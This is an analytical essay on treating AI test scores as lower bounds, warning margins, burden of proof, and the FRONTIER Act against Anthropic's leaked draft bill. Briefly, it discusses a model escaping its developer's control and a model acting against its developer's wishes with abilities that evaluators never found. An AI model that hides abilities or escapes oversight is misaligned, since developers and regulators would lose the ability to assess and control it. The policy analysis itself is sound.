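Here the estimate x is at or below the true level y. Once the true level is well above zero, the average shortfall is 1/k, where k is the detection rate. That is half a unit when k is 2 and two units when k is 0.5. If models gain one unit per period, evaluators with the better tests (k = 2) notice that a model has crossed the threshold about half a period late on average. With the weaker tests (k = 0.5), the average delay is about one and a half periods, and there is an 8 percent chance that evaluators still haven't noticed when models reach the top of the scale.

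The result is worse if evaluators lack good tests for the most dangerous abilities. When Bova and colleagues cut the detection rate to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of never detecting that the threshold had been crossed rose to about 10 percent with the better tests and 40 percent with the weaker ones. Setting a lower threshold helped, because more of the useful tests then lay above it.

The same formula gives the size of a margin. Suppose a rule triggers safeguards at a distance m below the danger threshold. When the true level reaches the threshold, the chance that the tests have already set off the trigger is 1 − e^(−km). For a 95 percent chance:

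m = ln(20)/k ≈ 3/k

| Detection rate | Average shortfall | Margin for a 95% chance of a warning in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 |

The trigger would be at 3.5 with the better tests, but it would have to be at −1 with the weaker ones. That is below the bottom of the scale, so the rule would treat every model as dangerous. When tests are too poor to set a usable margin, the remaining option is to classify a model as dangerous as a precaution. A company that wants to avoid this classification has a reason to pay for better tests.

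Nobody has measured k for a real set of tests, and the rates here are only illustrations. Bova and colleagues also assume that tests never give false alarms, although contamination and cheating can cause them. Their model is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for calculating a margin. In it, regulators do better by spreading effort between tests near the current estimate and harder ones above it, because a regulator with only very hard tests gets little warning as AI models approach the threshold.

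Even a well-chosen margin fails if the developer explains the warning away. Bova and colleagues describe how a company working to a deadline may dismiss the first signs of danger as false alarms, then put its remaining effort into justifying the dismissal.

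## Whether the lower-bound wording shifts the burden of proof

When a test can't settle whether a model is dangerous, somebody has to bear the cost of the doubt. Either the developer adds safeguards that may be unnecessary, or the public lives with a danger that the test may have missed. The burden of proof determines which. It combines three things that a law can set separately:

- The burden of producing evidence determines who has to run the tests and hand over the results.
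- The standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence has to be.
- The default determines what happens to the model if the evidence is missing or not convincing enough.

A single law can use several standards of proof. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model in an emergency. If the developer objects, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Someone who sues a licensed testing organization over a death or serious injury has to prove willful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence," a much higher standard. Emergency orders expire, so the developer can use the model again unless the Secretary acts.

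### What changes when a score becomes a lower bound

Suppose a law requires stronger safeguards for any model that a criminal group could use to solve at least half of a set of hacking tasks. The table shows whether the law would require these safeguards, depending on what the official learns from the test and who has to prove what.

| What the official learns | Developer must show the model is below 50 | Regulator must show it is at 50 or above |
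|---|---|---|
| The model can solve 38 percent and no more | No | No |
| The model can solve at least 38 percent | Yes | No |
| The model can solve at least 60 percent | Yes | Yes |

An official who mistakes 38 percent for the model's limit won't require safeguards, whether the developer has to prove safety or the regulator has to prove danger. Learning that the score is a lower bound changes the outcome only if the developer has to prove safety. In the notation used earlier, C ≥ 38 leaves open whether C is below 50. The developer therefore has not proved safety, but a regulator who had to prove danger would not have done so either.

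Once everyone understands that a low score is a lower bound, it no longer satisfies a duty to show that a model is safe. That duty has to come from a law, a contract or a company's own policy, not from the wording. An official who says "this is only a lower bound, so the developer must prove the model is safe" is adding a requirement that doesn't follow from the test result.

When a score, such as 60 percent, is above the threshold, the lower-bound wording helps whoever has to prove danger, because a better testing method can't reverse the finding.

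Real laws rarely demand logical certainty, so a developer with a score of 38 could still meet the burden of proof. It would also need evidence about the search, for example that its testers had more skill, money and access than the criminal group.

### The case for making developers prove safety

Developers can defend a release with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. According to Barnett and Thiergart, these arguments often rely on two premises. One is that a model probably can't cause harm with an ability it didn't show in testing. The other is that evaluators will see a weaker form of a dangerous ability before the dangerous form appears.

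Barnett and Thiergart think both premises are poorly supported. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best performance from a model. The warning signs may also not come first, because a single improvement could produce both the weaker and the dangerous form of an ability at once.

If a test score is a lower bound, safeguards have to cover more than the abilities the model has demonstrated, though nobody knows how much more. Barnett and Thiergart describe tests as showing the latest point at which someone has to act. On this view, a developer that wants to protect only against the demonstrated abilities should have to explain why that is enough.

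The argument is stronger for a model that might act against its developer's wishes. Human misuse involves only the abilities that people can bring out. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator had found, so it would not be enough to show that the evaluators were better than any attacker at bringing out its abilities.

Developers can also produce the evidence more easily than anyone else, because they have the model, the training records and usually a version that doesn't refuse requests. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that regulators will systematically neglect some risks if they have to meet too high a standard before acting. They point to debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for evidence-based policy served to delay regulation and protect industry.

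Casper and colleagues want governments to make AI risks easier to identify and study, and they propose 15 goals for doing so. They do not conclude that governments should act without evidence. Their argument is a good reason to make developers produce evidence, but a weaker reason to keep a model off the market whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

### The case for making regulators prove danger

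Any tested model might be more capable than its score shows, including old models that people have used for years without a catastrophe. Because this possibility applies equally to all models, it gives no reason to restrict a particular one. No test can rule it out, because someone can always propose another method. Developers therefore could not meet a requirement to disprove it, and regulators who were allowed to rely on it could justify almost any restriction.

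A government could also use the possibility as a pretext to restrict a company it disliked while leaving that company's rivals alone, and a court would have no evidence to contradict it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a related statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who called the power to halt a model "substantial" and argued for guarding it against abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry, since a government directive had led it to switch off two of its models in June.

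On this view, regulators should have to show marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds to what people could already do without it. The FRONTIER Act partly adopts this test. It counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available," and it excludes information that people can find in a similar form elsewhere. But "elsewhere" does not include other foundation models, the general-purpose models that the bill covers, so a developer could not excuse dangerous information by pointing out that a rival's model provides it too.

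In June, Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same software flaws as its own. The bill's exclusion for public information would probably not protect a company in that position. The company might still argue that help its rivals already sell is "publicly available," and the bill is unclear on this point.

Marginal risk is also hard to measure when scores are lower bounds. Suppose a new model scores 38 percent and the best existing model scores 35. The 3-point difference is not a lower bound on the added ability, because both scores could rise. If a better scaffold added 20 points to the new model and 5 to the existing one, the difference would grow to 18 points, but if the gains were reversed, the existing model would be 12 points ahead. Testing both models with equal effort makes the comparison fairer, but AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget, so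 equal effort may still understate the difference.

The objection is right that no one can ever refute the statement that a model's capability "might be higher" than its score. But that statement alone shows only that the chance of a missed danger is above zero. To decide whether that chance justifies a restriction, an official needs to know roughly how large it is and how much harm would come from restricting unnecessarily or from failing to restrict when needed.

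### How the costs settle the default

Let c be the cost of the safeguards, L the cost of a missed danger and p the chance that the model's true capability is above the threshold of 50. Suppose for simplicity that the safeguards work perfectly, and that a model above the threshold does cause the harm if nobody adds them. Then:

expected cost with safeguards = c

expected cost without safeguards = p × L

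Safeguards are worthwhile when the probability of danger, p, is greater than c/L, where c is the cost of the safeguards and L is the loss from a missed danger. If the loss is 20 times the cost, the threshold is 5 percent.

To estimate p, suppose evaluators have records of 40 similar tests that other teams later repeated with better methods. The new model scored 38, so it would need to gain more than 12 points to score above 50. If 6 of the 40 repeats produced such a gain, p is about 15 percent. These numbers and the costs in the table are invented.

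| Cost of safeguards | Cost of a missed danger | Safeguards pay if p is above | Require them at 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | No |
| 4 | 20 | 20% | No |
| 1 | 20 | 5% | Yes |
| 1 | 200 | 0.5% | Yes |

The score and the words "at least 38 percent" are the same in every row, but the right decision depends on how much the safeguard costs and how large the harm would be. A cheap safeguard against a very large harm should be the default even if the danger is unlikely. If the safeguard is expensive and the harm is modest, it should not be adopted until there is better evidence.

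The wording can still affect a decision by changing what the official believes about p. An official who thinks 38 percent is the model's limit will put p near zero and reject the safeguards in every row. Adding "at least" corrects that mistake but doesn't indicate whether p is 1 percent or 40 percent.

Forty tests also give only a rough estimate. Finding 6 cases out of 40 would be unsurprising if the true chance were anywhere from 7 to 29 percent. With a cost ratio of 1 to 20, the break-even point is 5 percent, so safeguards are worthwhile across that whole range and an official can act without better data. If the ratio is 4 to 20, the break-even point rises to 20 percent, which is inside the range, so more research could change the decision.

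Imperfect safeguards raise the break-even point. If they prevented only half the harm, it would rise from 5 percent to 10. The risk that a government would abuse its power if allowed to act on weak evidence would also raise the break-even point.

A legal standard can imply how much worse a missed danger is than the burden of safeguards, even if no one chose that ratio. If a regulator must show that a model is more likely than not above the threshold, the probability has to exceed 50 percent. That rule is right only if a missed danger is at most twice as bad as the burden of safeguards, and few people who worry about catastrophic misuse would accept that ratio. But the standard could apply to a different question, such as whether there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A court could then find that the chance exists without finding that catastrophe is likely.

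The default also affects whether the developer wants better tests. Suppose a further test could show for certain whether the model is above 50, and the developer pays for any safeguards. If the default is safeguards, the developer pays 1 without the test and an average of 0.15 with it, so it would spend up to 0.85 on testing. If the default is no safeguards, it pays nothing without the test and an average of 0.15 with it, so it would rather not know, even though the public faces an expected loss of 3.

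A government can solve this by ordering the developer to run the test, without changing the default. A legislator who thinks restrictions should require strong evidence can therefore still support making developers produce that evidence. No real test can prove that a model is below the threshold, so the value of p needs more attention.

### Putting a limit on "it might be higher"

Evaluators can replace the bare warning that a score is a lower bound with a claim that evidence could refute, for example by specifying an attacker's resources. They could claim that "no group with $50,000 and two skilled programmers could get above 50 percent," then test this by hiring a better team and seeing how high it scores.

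Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle for human misuse, but do not think current tests achieve it. Evaluators may not outperform a state, whose abilities are often secret. Evaluators' advantage over weaker attackers often comes from access to versions of the model that attackers can't get, and it disappears if someone steals the model. The claim therefore depends on the developer's security as well as its testing.

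Another way is to agree on a stopping rule before testing starts. Evaluators already use such rules for computing budgets, and they could also decide in advance how many new methods to try. Suppose they try k methods, picked in much the same way as an attacker would pick them, and none gets above the threshold. With 95 percent confidence, the share of such methods that would get above it is at most:

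1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If 10 methods have all failed to draw out a capability, the chance that another would succeed could still be as high as about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. It takes 59 failures to bring that figure below 5 percent. Even then, an attacker who tried ten methods could have up to a 40 percent chance of finding one that worked. A stopping rule is fair to the developer because it sets an end to the duty to test, but meeting it doesn't show that the danger is small unless the search was very large. Someone may also invent a method unlike any that the evaluators tried.

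Evaluators can use past gains in similar cases to set a probabilistic upper bound, a value that the true capability will stay below with a stated probability. If scores rose by more than 30 points in only 2 of the 40 repeated tests, evaluators could report a 95 percent probability that the true capability of the model that scored 38 percent is no higher than 68 percent. This bound allows for better methods, while the statistical limits described earlier cover only luck in one setup.

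Choosing a 95 percent bound implies a judgment about how much worse it is to miss a danger than to require safeguards. Requiring safeguards whenever the 95 percent upper bound is above the threshold is the same as requiring them whenever p, the probability that the true capability is above the threshold, is more than 5 percent. That rule fits a case where missing a danger would be 20 times as bad as requiring the safeguards. If it would be 200 times as bad, the matching bound would be 99.5 percent, and if it would be only twice as bad, 50 percent.

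With this kind of bound, the developer can realistically meet its burden by testing more thoroughly. Suppose more thorough testing raises the score from 38 to 41, and that among 40 earlier, equally thorough tests, only one score later rose by more than 9 points. The estimate of p would then fall from 15 to 2.5 percent. The developer would have a better case for lighter safeguards despite the higher score, because less of the model's ability is likely to remain undiscovered. However, one case in 40 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13 percent, so the developer would need a longer record to satisfy a strict regulator.

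The main difficulty is deciding which past tests count as similar. Evaluators can estimate the remaining gap fairly well if better methods usually bring diminishing returns. But if a new scaffold sometimes raises a model's score from 5 percent to 100 percent, as on Meta's test of memory flaws, a few such cases will push the upper bound close to 100 percent. It isn't clear which pattern fits current models better. Even from a very wide bound, officials can learn that testing can't show the model is safe and that they have to decide based on the consequences of each choice.

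Evaluators can check their bounds against later results and build a forecasting record, instead of only arguing about what might happen. If they publish twenty 95 percent upper bounds and other teams keep testing the same models, later results should exceed about one of the bounds. If the bounds were sound, results would exceed four or more only about 2 percent of the time, so that outcome would be strong evidence that the bounds were too low.

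Such a check works only if someone keeps testing old models, because a bound can't fail if nobody tries to break it. Companies may withdraw a model before outsiders can improve on the original score. The later testers also need about the same resources as the attacker named in the forecast.

Together, these methods answer much of the objection for misuse by attackers with limited resources. A regulator could specify the attacker, the required probability and when testing can stop, so a developer would know what it had to show. But the estimates are based on much less evidence for states that might steal a model, or for a model that acts on its own.

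### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic had already called for governments to have the power to stop dangerous releases, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported. The draft sets a demanding test for using that power.

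Under the conditions described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk has to be foreseeable and imminent, and it has to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It also has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make the case itself.

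Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators developers must hire. A judge who had never run a test might therefore have to decide whether the evaluators had tried hard enough.

Under this draft, the model that scored 38 stays available, because the government loses if it can't prove its case. Even a score of 60 would not be enough by itself, because Commerce would also have to connect the ability with an imminent harm. For example, AISI got the Zero Energy result with the safeguards off, so Commerce would need other evidence that attackers could get around them.

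Hashim also reports that the court must consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the decision example, this means the draft includes c but not L. A court would already have to find a catastrophic risk before blocking anything, which may limit the effect of the omission, but it could still influence how a judge weighs a close case.

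In response to the criticism that the draft puts "too high a burden of proof on Commerce," Cimino wrote that the aim was for a court to act quickly against a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, much as courts can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Cimino agreed that the bar should not be so high that the government never uses the power.

Mowshowitz replied that the comparison doesn't hold, because workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while some mistakes with advanced AI may be impossible to undo. This amounts to claiming that L is very large. Even workplace safety law, Mowshowitz added, lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the company. Mowshowitz would likewise have the government block a model first and argue about it afterward.

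The FRONTIER Act comes closer to that approach:

| | Who makes the case | Standard | What happens without enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department, before a court | Foreseeable and imminent risk, which the court judges for itself | The model stays available |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Secretary of Commerce, at a hearing if the developer asks for one | "Adequate evidence" | The restriction ends within 45 days |
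| FRONTIER Act, final order | Secretary of Commerce, in a written finding | A court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | The restriction ends after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office confirms that the Secretary has to justify the order at the hearing. This burden is lighter than it sounds, because the Secretary makes the final decision and can choose the hearing officer. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims.

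The difference could be decisive for the model that scored 38. A Secretary who explained why there was a 15 percent chance of a much higher score, and why that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, might persuade a court that the order was not arbitrary. The same explanation could fail before a judge who decided the question afresh. Saying only that the score might be higher should fail under either bill, because the FRONTIER Act requires a factual basis for a final order.

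The time limits also answer part of the unfalsifiability objection. To renew a final order, the Secretary must make a new finding based on the facts then, and can't issue a second provisional order against the same use without materially different facts. A short restriction is also less of a burden than a permanent one, so a lower probability of harm can justify it, provided that the harm might occur in that time or that officials use the time to test the model properly.

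The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to produce evidence by hiring a licensed organization to assess them and giving it access to their records, but the government still has to justify an emergency order. The organization weighs the probability and size of the model's expected benefits against those of its catastrophic risk. If a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, the organization can lose its license unless it shows that it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out, so it has a reason to search thoroughly. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators need no license, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price.

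Both bills would limit other ways of stopping a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft bars other agencies and officials from suspending models. Cimino maintained that the draft would leave in place national security powers, including the export controls that the government used against Anthropic in June.

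### Proposals that put more of the burden on developers

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed that developers above a certain computing threshold submit their models to a Department of Energy testing program before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would reverse the default by keeping untested models off the market.

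A duty to submit a model for testing doesn't settle what happens after the test. If the law requires only that the testers find no dangerous ability, the model that scored 38 would pass, and a weak test helps the developer. If the developer has to show that the ability is absent, the same score is not enough. A law that puts this burden on the developer therefore needs to define clearance in terms of a specific attacker, level of effort and probability. Without that definition, officials could refuse or approve every model and claim to be applying the same rule in either case.

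CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules through June 2026, finds that the most pro-regulatory state bills failed to gain traction, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This is better evidence of what legislatures will accept than of where the burden of proof should lie.

### Whether the wording has changed official decisions

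There does not seem to be a documented case in which an official decided differently because evaluators called a score a lower bound. The closest examples come from companies. Anthropic, for instance, applied precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it had doubts about the model's safety, because its own policy already required it to show safety.

Officials sometimes repeat a caveat, as Prime Minister Burnham did when quoting AISI's letter, but nothing in that episode shows that the caveat changed a decision. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that worrying test results could help build support for safety requirements. That is plausible, but the support would come from the results and need not depend on how evaluators describe their limits.

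Incidents are more clearly connected to official action. In July 2026, members of the House unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the bill followed what was called an "unprecedented" cyber incident. Hashim likewise credits a summer of incidents and warnings from employees with changing the politics of AI safety. Neither account isolates the cause, and lawmakers may already have been working on similar ideas.

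The reaction to Anthropic's draft shows that people in policy fight over wording when it has legal force. Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite the language on overriding state laws, which it called "not precise enough." Cimino promised only to continue the discussion about the burden Commerce would have to meet before blocking a model.
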